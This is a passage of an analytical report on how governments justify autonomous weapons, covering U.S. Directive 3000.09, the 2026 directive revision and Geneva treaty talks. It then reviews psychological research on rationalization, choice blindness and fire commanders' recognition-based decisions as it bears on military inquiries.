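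Governments and their advisers defend autonomous weapons by arguing that they act faster and more precisely than people, kill fewer civilians and keep soldiers out of danger. They also expect the weapons to work when an enemy jams the radio link, to save manpower and to help them match rivals' programmes. Most of these reasons bear only indirectly on whether a machine should make under-determined decisions. If two targets are both acceptable, a missile's accuracy is no reason to let the machine choose between them, because an accurate missile will also hit the one a person chooses. Speed and jamming are more directly relevant, because the need to act quickly or the loss of the radio link can prevent a person from choosing at all.

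### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012. As of March 2026, its latest update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), requires that weapons leave their users "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further instructions from an operator.

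Some weapons need no senior review. The most important exemption covers autonomous weapons that, under an operator's supervision, defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not apply at all to mines, or to munitions that an operator guides by laser or wire.

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Different groups also define "autonomous weapons" differently, as an article in Just Security points out, which adds to the confusion. Human Rights Watch (2023)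 complained that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who will determine it.

The vague wording has a practical defence. A ship's gun that fires at missiles needs a different kind of supervision from a weapon that searches a valley for tanks, and one fixed rule would suit neither. But the wording also lets officials decide how much human judgment to require, and they do so largely out of public view. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop (2026) called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

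President Trump ordered another revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required annual reviews afterwards. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the haste and asked defense secretary Pete Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). He also asked whether the department had assessed the risk of adversaries using accidents with these weapons to get American forces shut out of allied territory. Other members of Congress want to put some of the rules into law. A defense bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would require human judgment, again without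 detailing what that means, and make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Congress should also adopt the revised directive once the Pentagon issues it.

The June memorandum also requires that contracts or other means prevent AI suppliers from blocking or disabling a system that soldiers depend on, or materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they may grant waivers of up to a year. The Pentagon has been in dispute with suppliers over autonomous uses of their products. By late September a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to a headline on C4ISRNET's *A new performance evaluation metric, and long-range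 delivery drones* (2026).

The memorandum justifies the contract terms as protection for soldiers, who might otherwise lose a tool in the middle of a mission, but it cites no case in which a supplier's restrictions interrupted an operation. The government's better argument is that when several military options are acceptable, elected officials and the commanders under them have a claim to choose that a software company lacks. However, removing the company's limits does not ensure that a commander makes the choice, because the model's training may still determine it.

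### The reasons and the evidence for them

Evidence for any of these reasons has to come from comparing an autonomous weapon with a realistic alternative, which is usually a guided or remotely operated weapon whose target a person selects, and rarely an unguided bomb.

| Reason | Comparison that would support it |
|---|---|
| Precision and fewer civilian deaths | Civilian deaths over a whole campaign, against those from equally well-guided weapons that people aim |
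| Speed | Time available before impact, against the time an operator needs |
| Protecting one's own troops | Losses, including friendly fire, against those with remotely operated weapons |
| Jammed communications | Missions completed and wrong targets hit under jamming, with and without autonomous targeting |
| Manpower | People needed per mission, including analysts and maintenance crews |
| Rivals' programmes | Signs that rivals field such weapons, and that similar weapons counter them better than other defences |

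The United States makes the fullest official case for precision in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), another paper for the Geneva talks. It argues that weapons that find and track targets automatically can strike more accurately, so an army can fire fewer of them and use smaller warheads. One example was a bomb then under development, which was meant to search for, classify and prioritize targets using radar and infrared sensors. Software could also alert commanders to civilians they had overlooked.

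The paper states that "smart" weapons "have been shown to reduce risks of harm to civilians", but it cites no study for this and gives no casualty figures. Its footnotes mostly cite manufacturers, news reports and military fact sheets. Its most striking example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. But a person selects the target of a laser-guided bomb, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by laser. The bridge is good evidence for guided weapons, but an army can use those without letting weapons select their targets.

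A better example is the CBU-105, which releases smaller munitions that use sensors to detect and attack individual armoured vehicles, whereas an older cluster bomb would scatter explosives over the whole area. Using sensors probably spares some civilians, but the paper does not report how often the munitions have selected the wrong vehicle.

More precise weapons may also lead to more attacks. In its 2017 paper, the United States acknowledged that smart weapons might allow attacks in places where dumb ones would kill too many civilians. Suppose an air force carries out 100 attacks that kill an average of two civilians each, or 200 in all. If new weapons halve the deaths per attack but make 250 attacks acceptable, 250 civilians die. The extra attacks might still be worth making, but the average per attack would not show that total deaths had risen. In the same passage, the United States added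 that states need not use smart weapons whenever they have them, so it claimed the humanitarian benefit without accepting a duty to provide it.

The argument from speed is easier to support, at least for defence. If a missile flies at 300 metres per second and a ship first detects it 6 kilometres away, the crew has 20 seconds to respond. An operator who needs eight seconds to approve each interception can approve two. If five missiles arrive together, the other three get through unless the system fires without waiting for approval. Navies can measure all of these quantities, and the directive's exemption for supervised defences refers specifically to "time-critical or saturation attacks."

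Both American papers add that automated defences give commanders more time to respond to an attack. Commanders commonly fire back at where the rockets came from, and if they must do so at once, they have little time to check for civilians. A machine that shoots down the rockets takes over a decision that nobody could usefully make, and gives commanders longer to consider returning fire.

This reasoning does not apply to weapons that search for targets, since nobody has to attack a parked truck within 20 seconds. Yet in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, the United States named automated target selection as a way to "improve speed, precision, and accuracy." Hegseth seems to have meant a third kind of speed, that of adopting new weapons, when he said in September 2026 that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as Reuters reported in The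 Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In a memorandum on counter-drone systems that month, summarized in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he called for legal reviews of such weapons to be finished within ten days of lawyers receiving the information they need. He also told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The Pentagon may well need to buy weapons faster, but that does not justify letting them fire without human approval.

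The 2018 paper argues that robots can protect soldiers' lives by scouting ahead of a patrol, and that soldiers under less threat can hold their fire and take more care to avoid harming civilians. Remotely operated robots already provide most of this protection, because the soldier is away from the danger whether or not the robot picks its own targets. Autonomy adds protection when operators would otherwise have to stay close to the front, and reduces it if the weapon attacks its own side. Neither the paper nor the June memorandum gives figures for either effect.

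Neither of the two papers mentions jamming, but Hepworth and colleagues do, because their case for mission command rests partly on an enemy's ability to disrupt communications links. The 2017 paper comes closest to an argument about manpower in stating that efficiency allows "fewer resources to accomplish more military purposes."

The war in Ukraine is the obvious source of evidence on both. Outgunned in armour and aircraft, Ukraine turned to cheap drones, which cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to an estimate cited by Reuters. That figure does not separate drones flown by people from any that select their own targets, so it can't show what autonomy contributed. A count of completed missions would not be enough either. A drone that loses its link to its operator and carries on makes all its remaining choices unsupervised, and an army would need to know how many of those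 choices were mistakes.

The June memorandum claims that competitors deploy military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties." It names no country or weapon, though the government may have classified evidence. The claim can also help make itself true. If planners in Moscow and Beijing read the memorandum as Americans read reports of Russian and Chinese programmes, each side will take the other's response as evidence of a threat. Even a proven threat justifies only a defence against it, which might be a jammer or a gun that shoots down drones.

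### The case for a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks autonomous weapons make it harder to obey the law, because armies have difficulty predicting and limiting what the weapons will do. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC wants states to ban those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and warns that armed groups and criminals could get weapons that target people.

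The 2017 American paper answers the point about assessments by arguing that people make them and the weapon doesn't have to. This argument works well for a weapon launched at a known convoy in a desert. It works less well the longer a weapon roams, because the commander must judge whether civilian harm would be excessive without knowing the target. The point about criminals is a weaker argument for a treaty, since criminals would not sign it, though a ban might reduce the number of weapons they could steal or copy.

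The ICRC's claim about unpredictability is partly empirical. Armies hold test records that would help settle it by showing how often weapons did something their operators had not expected. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. The United States (2019) has argued that the technology could make possible violations easier to investigate, and publishing the results of such investigations would be one way to show this. Only governments can end the secrecy that leaves both sides short of evidence. Some objections to these weapons do not depend on such records, because a person may object to machines that target people however reliable the machines are.

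Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The first multilateral meeting on the subject was in May 2014, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014). Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that by autumn 2021 most parties to the convention wanted a new binding instrument, while a minority considered existing law sufficient. In 2022, Russia contributed a paper on the application of international law, which the UN's disarmament research institute lists in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies* (2023). Fourteen governments, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a draft protocol, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

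The convention's Seventh Review Conference was supposed to decide what came next. Before it met, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. All 128 parties have to agree, so any one can block a decision. Diplomats said some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported.

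The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to negotiate an instrument, as 163 of them had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports both reactions. States have now agreed to write an instrument, which they had not done in 12 years of meetings, but they still disagree, as they did in 2021, about whether it will be binding.

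### Whether the weapons came before the reasons

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, and her co-authors argue that the way militaries used air-defence systems settled how much human control counts as acceptable, before any public debate took place. Roughly, their account is that navies and armies automated these systems because operators could not keep up with fast missiles, which reduced the operator's job to watching a machine and stopping it if something looked wrong. As the systems spread, this small role came to seem normal, and governments that later debated autonomous weapons took it as a standard. The argument doesn't require that anyone lied, since a practice can set a standard without anyone deciding that it should.

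The dates support Bode's view. American warships have carried the Phalanx gun since about 1980, more than 30 years before the first version of Directive 3000.09 and the first Geneva meeting. The 2018 American paper states at the outset that it draws on "existing State practice" to identify humanitarian benefits. Its drafters looked for humane features in weapons that armies already had or were developing. Some humanitarian reasons are much older, though. The paper notes that a 1907 Hague convention already held that naval mines and torpedoes should become harmless after serving their purpose.

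A passage in the 2017 paper supports Bode more directly, by using past practice to argue against a new requirement. It says that armed forces have used homing missiles for many years, and that these weapons have never been required to determine for themselves whether an attack is lawful. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because a homing missile, as the 2018 paper describes it, finds the target its operator intends to hit, while someone who launches an autonomous weapon may have no particular target in mind.

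The 2012 directive might have exempted supervised air defences even if no navy had used them before, because missiles would still have been too fast for people to react to. Existing use and missile speed may each have been enough to lead to the exemption. Early drafts would be better evidence of why it was included than the final text. Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive and later wrote a commentary on the new version, published by CNAS (Scharre, 2023).

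The same test gives a clearer result for civilian protection. The 2017 paper implies that armies would want these weapons even if they spared no civilians. According to the paper, improving efficiency "is done for sound military reasons," and the same capabilities can also reduce the risk to civilians, which makes civilian protection a welcome side effect. Because the paper gives the military reason openly, its argument is not a rationalization, though a speech that mentioned only the civilians would come closer to being one.

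Rivals' programmes are a weaker explanation. A government that wanted these weapons only because its rivals had them should welcome a binding treaty that restricted everyone, yet Russia and the United States both opposed one. Either government could still be sincere in citing its rivals if it expected the other to cheat. Inspectors cannot easily tell from looking at a drone whether its software waits for a person's approval, and a ban that nobody can verify may favour whoever breaks it.

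Officials have also changed their emphasis over time. In Geneva in 2018 they talked mostly about civilians, and in 2026 Hegseth talked about the pace of war and cheap, precise strikes. But Hegseth was addressing soldiers, while the 2018 paper was addressed to diplomats, and nobody had refuted the earlier reason, which the June memorandum repeats. The change therefore seems only a little like the colonel's, who produces a new reason when the old one fails. The test needs a reason that has publicly failed, such as through a finding that an autonomous weapon killed more civilians than the weapon it replaced. Governments that keep their reviews secret are unlikely to face such a finding.

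Defenders of American policy can reply that doctrine and review came first. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already required senior approval before formal development and again before fielding, and according to the 2017 paper, lawyers also review certain autonomous weapons at both points. This is a good reply for new weapons that went through the process after 2012, provided the department followed its own rules. It does not apply to the older air-defence systems Bode has in mind, and the directive exempts many of their successors from senior review.

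The lawyers also ask a narrower question than Bode does. They generally ask whether a weapon would be illegal in all circumstances, and according to the 2017 paper, autonomy alone does not make it so. A weapon can pass their review even if they never consider how much human judgment it should leave to its users. The senior officials are supposed to consider this, but they do so in private, which is compatible with Bode's claim that practice advanced faster than public debate.

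On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The same day he created Project Agincourt to prepare for the command by 1 October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A day later the acting secretary of the Army ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by the 2028 fiscal year. The project's leaders did not explain how they would judge what they bought until 19 October. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their letter, which said "Evidence will decide outcomes" and that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems survive. The letter did not specify when operational testing would begin. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous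 Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the project's leadership had set near-term deadlines for the command by early December.

The Pentagon has therefore committed to having autonomous systems before seeing the promised evidence, which will help it choose among them. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody can test a weapon before deciding to build it, and the war in Ukraine had given planners some evidence about drones. The president still has to establish the command, the Senate has to confirm its commander, and Congress may have to legislate for the budget powers Hegseth wants. If the trials go badly and the Pentagon abandons the plan, performance was probably one of its actual reasons for the plan. If officials instead find a different reason to keep the command, the colonel's example will fit them much better than it does now.

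## Whether commanders decide first and find reasons afterwards

A commander in battle may have less than a minute to make a decision, and may not have to explain it until an inquiry months later. The argument that little is lost by delegating under-determined decisions to machines depends on how often such explanations are rationalizations. Most of the relevant experiments used students or shoppers, but researchers have also interviewed fire officers about decisions that put lives at risk.

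### Explaining a choice of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was of the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

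In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then did an apparently unrelated word task. Memorizing "ocean-moon", for example, made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight pairs, memorizing the words doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

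Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own responses by considering what would plausibly cause someone to respond that way. They tested this with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, yet 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect, so those who had read it were probably guessing too.

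Such guesses can be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An officer who calls off an attack because a school bus has driven into the target area will probably report the reason correctly. The experiments don't measure how often people misreport their reasons in general, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were bad at finding such situations, since most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect.

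Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, interprets the stocking study differently. Someone who doesn't report a reason may still have access to it, and a shopper who has to name the best of four identical pairs may sensibly give an implausible answer because there is no correct one. An officer who picked between two acceptable plans may likewise rank them for an inquiry that asks for a ranking, without being deceived about how the choice came about.

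People did much better in a recent set of studies whose choices resemble the one between plans A and B. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked each participant to make 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or plot quality. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers calculated the weights that best fitted their choices. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the stated and calculated weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and could earn money for accuracy, judged that person's weights less well. The participants therefore seem to have known something about their choices that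 an outsider could not infer.

About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding them lowered the average correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants' reports of how they combined the attributes, such as whether they took a shortcut, matched the calculations less closely. Morris and colleagues also criticize the studies of the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes, which only 40 per cent of their own participants did.

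These results are compatible with the stocking study. The attributes of the homes were visible and were good reasons for choosing one, but the position of a pair of stockings is no reason to think it better made. A colonel may know that he put civilians ahead of speed without noticing that he also tends to prefer whichever plan his staff presents last. His account of a single battle is also harder to check, because Morris and colleagues calculated a person's weights from 100 choices, while one decision for plan A shows only that the colonel's weight on speed, if he used one, was at least 4/7.

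### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues published the first experiment on what they called choice blindness. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. The experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants reported only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 70 per cent of the swaps remained undetected after the experiment, and some participants explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

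*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference between these explanations and genuine ones in certainty, specificity, emotionality or complexity. An inquiry therefore shouldn't treat a confident and detailed explanation as proof that the stated reason led to the decision. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes that other researchers have reproduced choice blindness with consumer products, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms.

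People who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which then showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later told them about the swaps and asked which pictures had been switched, they identified 83 per cent of those they had let pass. Their pupils had widened at wrong pictures they did not mention, which suggests surprise. Some participants said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others said they thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

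A second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white faces like those in the original study. They later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported. That figure may understate what they noticed, because people remember unfamiliar faces badly. The 83 per cent may overstate it, because participants who knew about the trick could work out which pictures it must have involved. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge both problems but still call their evidence conclusive. A computer error is also easier to suspect than a card trick. Their results show that many participants who seemed blind to the swaps were not, though some may have been.

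Ten people in the first experiment never objected to a swap, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. If they remembered correctly, they had knowingly defended choices they did not make. A staff officer does much the same when defending a superior's plan that he had argued against. He knows what he really thought, so a confidential interview might reveal it, but an interview would not help with an officer who sincerely believes a false account of his own reasons.

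### Acting on recognition

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model in 1985 to explain how experienced fire commanders act without comparing options. It has four main steps:

1. The commander recognizes the situation as typical of a kind he has met before. He therefore knows which signs matter, what he can achieve and what to expect next.
2. A course of action that usually works in such situations comes to mind.
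3. He imagines carrying it out in this particular place and looks for anything that would go wrong.
4. If it seems workable, he orders it. If not, he adjusts it or thinks of another.

If events don't match a commander's expectations, he reassesses the situation. According to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* on Gary Klein's website, the model's most critical claim is that experience can make even the first option a person thinks of a plausible one.

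The main evidence comes from *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), which reports interviews with 26 fire officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. The officers described 32 difficult incidents, in which the researchers identified 156 points where an officer could have acted differently. Officers compared options at 18 of these points (11.5 per cent). At 127 (81 per cent), they recognized the situation and acted without considering an alternative. At the other 11, they had to devise a solution to an unfamiliar problem. The officers made most of the decisions in less than a minute. In an account from the USDA Forest Service, one of the researchers recalls that the officers said they had never made any decisions and simply followed procedures.

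The officers compared options more often at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week. They did so at 8 of the 22 decision points there, against 10 of 134 elsewhere, and nearly always in a group. The local firefighters had never faced anything like this fire, and several departments had to work together. A headquarters planning an operation over several days is in a situation more like this one than like an ordinary house fire.

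One officer led his crew into a burning house and directed water at the apparent source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house became very hot and very quiet. He said he had no idea what was going on, but he suddenly ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source of the fire was in the basement. He attributed the order to a "sixth sense." Klein and colleagues infer that he had reacted to a pattern that did not fit, because a fire that hot should have been louder and responded to the water.

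The case illustrates how an expert's fast judgment can rest on good reasons that the expert cannot state. An inquiry that judged the officer by his explanation would have underrated his decision. He also did not invent a reason when he didn't know one, so people who act first do not always rationalize later. But the explanation about heat and noise came from the researchers, also after the event, and nobody could test it. Officers are also more likely to remember a hunch that saved a crew than one that led to a needless withdrawal.

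Klein and colleagues relied on interviews after the event, and four of the 32 incidents were more than five years old. They cite Nisbett and Wilson's paper as a reason to be cautious about this method. Interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves, and the researchers did not formally check whether different people would classify the decisions the same way. In their favour, they first probed for signs that an officer had compared options and looked for other descriptions only when they found none. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990) later interviewed commanders of wildland firefighters while the fires were still burning, so their study relied less on memory, but it still depended on what commanders said about themselves.

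If the model is right about military commanders, an inquiry may ask a commander to explain a comparison he never made. Suppose the colonel recognized the town as one he could take quickly, thought of plan A, imagined the advance and gave the order without considering plan B. He acted on a real reason for A, the enemy reserve nearby. But if the inquiry asks why he preferred A to B, his only true answer is that he did not compare them. If he says that speed outweighed the extra danger to civilians, he is rationalizing, because he never weighed the two, even though he did care about speed. Experienced commanders may therefore report accurately why a plan looked good to them and still invent their reasons for preferring it to another.

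### Staffs that score several plans

Klein and colleagues contrast recognition with the standard analytical method, in which a decision-maker lists the full range of options, chooses the criteria, estimates how well each option meets each criterion, and adds up the scores. Military staffs use a version of this method when they have time, drafting several courses of action and scoring them against weighted criteria. The reasons are then supposed to come before the decision.

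But a commander may favour one plan before the scoring begins, and the staff may know or guess which. Suppose plan A averages 6 and plan B 6.5 when speed and civilian safety have equal weight. A staff officer who knows that the colonel favours A suggests adding surprise as a third criterion, on which A scores 8 and B scores 6. With all three weighted equally, A now leads by 6.67 to 6.33. Nobody has altered a score or argued that speed matters more than civilian safety, and surprise is a legitimate criterion. The staff also wrote everything down before the attack, so an investigator who checked only the dates would find nothing wrong.

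The firefighting studies can't show how often this happens in military headquarters. The US Army paid for the original research, and according to the report, the results went into further work with staff officers training at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. To judge whether a staff's comparison guided the decision, a researcher would need to know when the commander first expressed a preference, whether the criteria or weights changed afterwards, and how often the commander's preferred option lost. Frequent losses would be good evidence that the scoring has some influence. If the preferred option always wins, the staff may be adjusting its scores to match the commander's preference, or the commander may have good judgment.

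### Reasons that are useful even if invented

In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) defends rationalization as a way of learning from one's own behaviour. He describes it as rational action in reverse. A person acting rationally shoots a man because he believes that the man threatens his life and that only a bullet will stop him. In rationalization, the person shoots first and then concludes that the man was a threat. People often come to believe the reasons they construct.

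Cushman argues that instincts, habits and social norms contain useful information that conscious reasoning lacks. A crawling infant pulls back from a ledge by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then infers that it pulled back because heights are dangerous, it is wrong about its reason but right about heights. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. A soldier might learn in the same way. After long training, he may stop at a patch of disturbed earth before thinking about it, and then conclude that the road is probably mined. He can now tell others what to look for, which he could not do from the reflex alone.

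The benefit depends on whether the habit is reliable, and Cushman claims only that rationalization helps on average. He grants that it would do harm if people acted only from sound reasoning or plain error. Someone who wants cookies, knows they are in the kitchen and absent-mindedly walks into the living room should not conclude that the cookies are there. A soldier who shoots in panic and then decides that the man was a threat makes a similar mistake, and may shoot sooner next time. He may never correct it, because he may not find out whether the man was armed. An army can treat an invented reason as an idea to test in training, but investigators need to know what the soldier actually saw.

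Stafford concludes that psychologists have exaggerated the evidence for rationalization, partly because of the size of the effect. In Jack Brehm's classic 1956 experiment, people chose between two household items that they valued about equally, such as a toaster and a radio. Afterwards they rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. Stafford calculates an average change of about 11 per cent of the rating scale. In a later experiment, which tricked people into thinking they had already chosen between two holiday destinations, the change was only about 1 per cent.

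A change of 11 per cent would rarely reverse a clear preference, but scores can be close in under-determined decisions. With equal weights, plan A averages 6 and plan B averages 6.5. If a colonel who chose A later remembers its speed score as 9.1 instead of 8, A's average rises to 6.55, which puts it ahead of B. A change of 1 per cent would leave B ahead. After the larger change, he might choose A at the next town because choosing it at the last one had raised the score he remembers.

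Such a change can be reasonable. On Chang's account, a person who commits to one of two options on a par gains a reason to prefer it. The colonel's higher rating might therefore reflect a commitment instead of self-deception, though a researcher could not tell which from the ratings alone.

### Expecting to explain a decision

People who know they will have to justify a choice may choose differently. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when this expectation reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) applies this research to intelligence analysts. In some experiments, people who expected to have to justify their judgments estimated probabilities better and took contrary evidence more seriously. In others, they became defensive, put more resources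 into failing projects, or let barely relevant information distract them.

One researcher told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The forms that help require an audience that people respect and whose views they don't know, and no pressure to defend past statements or actions. An inquiry into a past strike puts this pressure on the commander. A planning meeting could meet the conditions better if the senior officer withheld his preference until the staff had finished. If the staff know that he wants speed, they can recommend plan A and prepare the argument he expects. *Do the Right Thing* similarly reports that accountability did not always lead advertising professionals in a simulated meeting to emphasize the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they answered to.

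Tetlock and Mellers distinguish between holding people accountable for their results and for how they reached a judgment. In an under-determined decision, judging the colonel by the result mostly rewards or punishes luck, because both plans were acceptable when he chose. Judging how he decided is fairer, but critics warn that this can become a ritual in which people focus on convincing superiors of their rigour. The staff that added surprise as a third criterion would look more rigorous than one that used only two.

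Expecting to be questioned can also improve a commander's decision without giving him the reason he acts on. Suppose the colonel sees a good opportunity for plan A but sends scouts to check the route for civilians because he knows an inquiry might follow. They find a crowded market, and he calls off the attack. Had they found nothing, he would have gone ahead, and he might have falsely claimed at the inquiry to have compared A and B. In both cases, the prospect of an inquiry reduced the risk to civilians. If a machine replaced the colonel, someone would have to make sure the route was still checked.

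A colonel may also choose plan B because it will be easier to defend, then tell the inquiry that he chose it because it was safer for civilians. He thought of that reason before the attack and may have written it down. But if he would have ordered plan A had he not expected to be questioned, his real reason for choosing B was to avoid blame.

### From the laboratory to lethal decisions

The people in these experiments had little to lose. Grassi and colleagues found that participants reported more swaps when they had been confident in their choice and, in the experiment with faces, when the two faces differed more in attractiveness. They cite an earlier experiment in which children noticed about 85 per cent of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate. An officer who court-martialled the mutineers would certainly notice if the file recorded a pardon. Choice blindness of the original kind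 is therefore unlikely in grave decisions, although an officer could still forget or misjudge why he made one.

Higher stakes do not guarantee more accurate reports. Grassi and colleagues told some participants that choosing well would improve their chances in a draw for 50-euro vouchers, and these people reported no more swaps than the others. Lethal decisions also give people a motive to lie that shoppers choosing stockings do not have. Experiments on honest mistakes leave out this motive, so they can't show how often officers give false reasons.

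Fire officers are a closer comparison because they are experienced and their decisions can kill people. But they have no opponent trying to deceive them, people rarely disagree about whether to put a fire out, and officers see within minutes whether the water is working. A commander may face only one mutiny in a career, and experience of earlier cases could not show that a pardon is better than a court martial if the reasons leave both open. The research on recognition is therefore better evidence about quick tactical decisions than about slow and unusual ones.

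An exercise with serving officers could test the question more directly. Each officer would decide many similar cases in which the researchers varied one good reason and one irrelevant influence. Suppose officers choose plan A in 75 per cent of cases when the enemy reserve is near and in 35 per cent when it is far away. They also choose plan A in 60 per cent of cases when they hear about that plan last and in 50 per cent when they hear about it first. If they all cite the reserve and nobody cites the briefing order, their reports are incomplete, but the reserve's distance affected their choices four times as much as the briefing order did. If they cited the reserve although its distance made no difference, they would be rationalizing.

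The same exercise could test whether staffs fit their weights to the commander's preference. The researchers would tell some staffs that he favours A, tell others that he favours B, and tell the rest nothing. The staffs would be fitting their weights if the first group gave speed an average weight of 0.6 and the second gave it 0.5. Interviews a few weeks later, some confidential and some in front of a board of inquiry, could help separate honest mistakes from deliberate ones.

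An exercise cannot reproduce the fear of being killed or the knowledge of having killed someone. In real operations, commanders could record a short reason before each planned strike, and researchers could later compare these notes with what the commanders told an inquiry. The comparison would show how often their explanations changed, though not whether the first one was their actual reason for the strike. If prosecutors could read the notes, commanders would write them with a trial in mind. Armies would probably have to keep the notes confidential to make them useful, and the families of people killed in the strikes would have good reason to object.

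## Stated reasons for wars and strikes, compared with the record

For a few wars and strikes, the public can already compare what leaders said in private beforehand with what they said later, usually because someone leaked a document or an inquiry obtained it. An investigator can ask when a reason first appeared, whether the decision would have been the same without it, and what officials did once it failed. The 2003 invasion of Iraq has by far the fullest record. Less is public about the 2020 killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and most of the record of an American strike on an Iranian school in 2026 is still secret.

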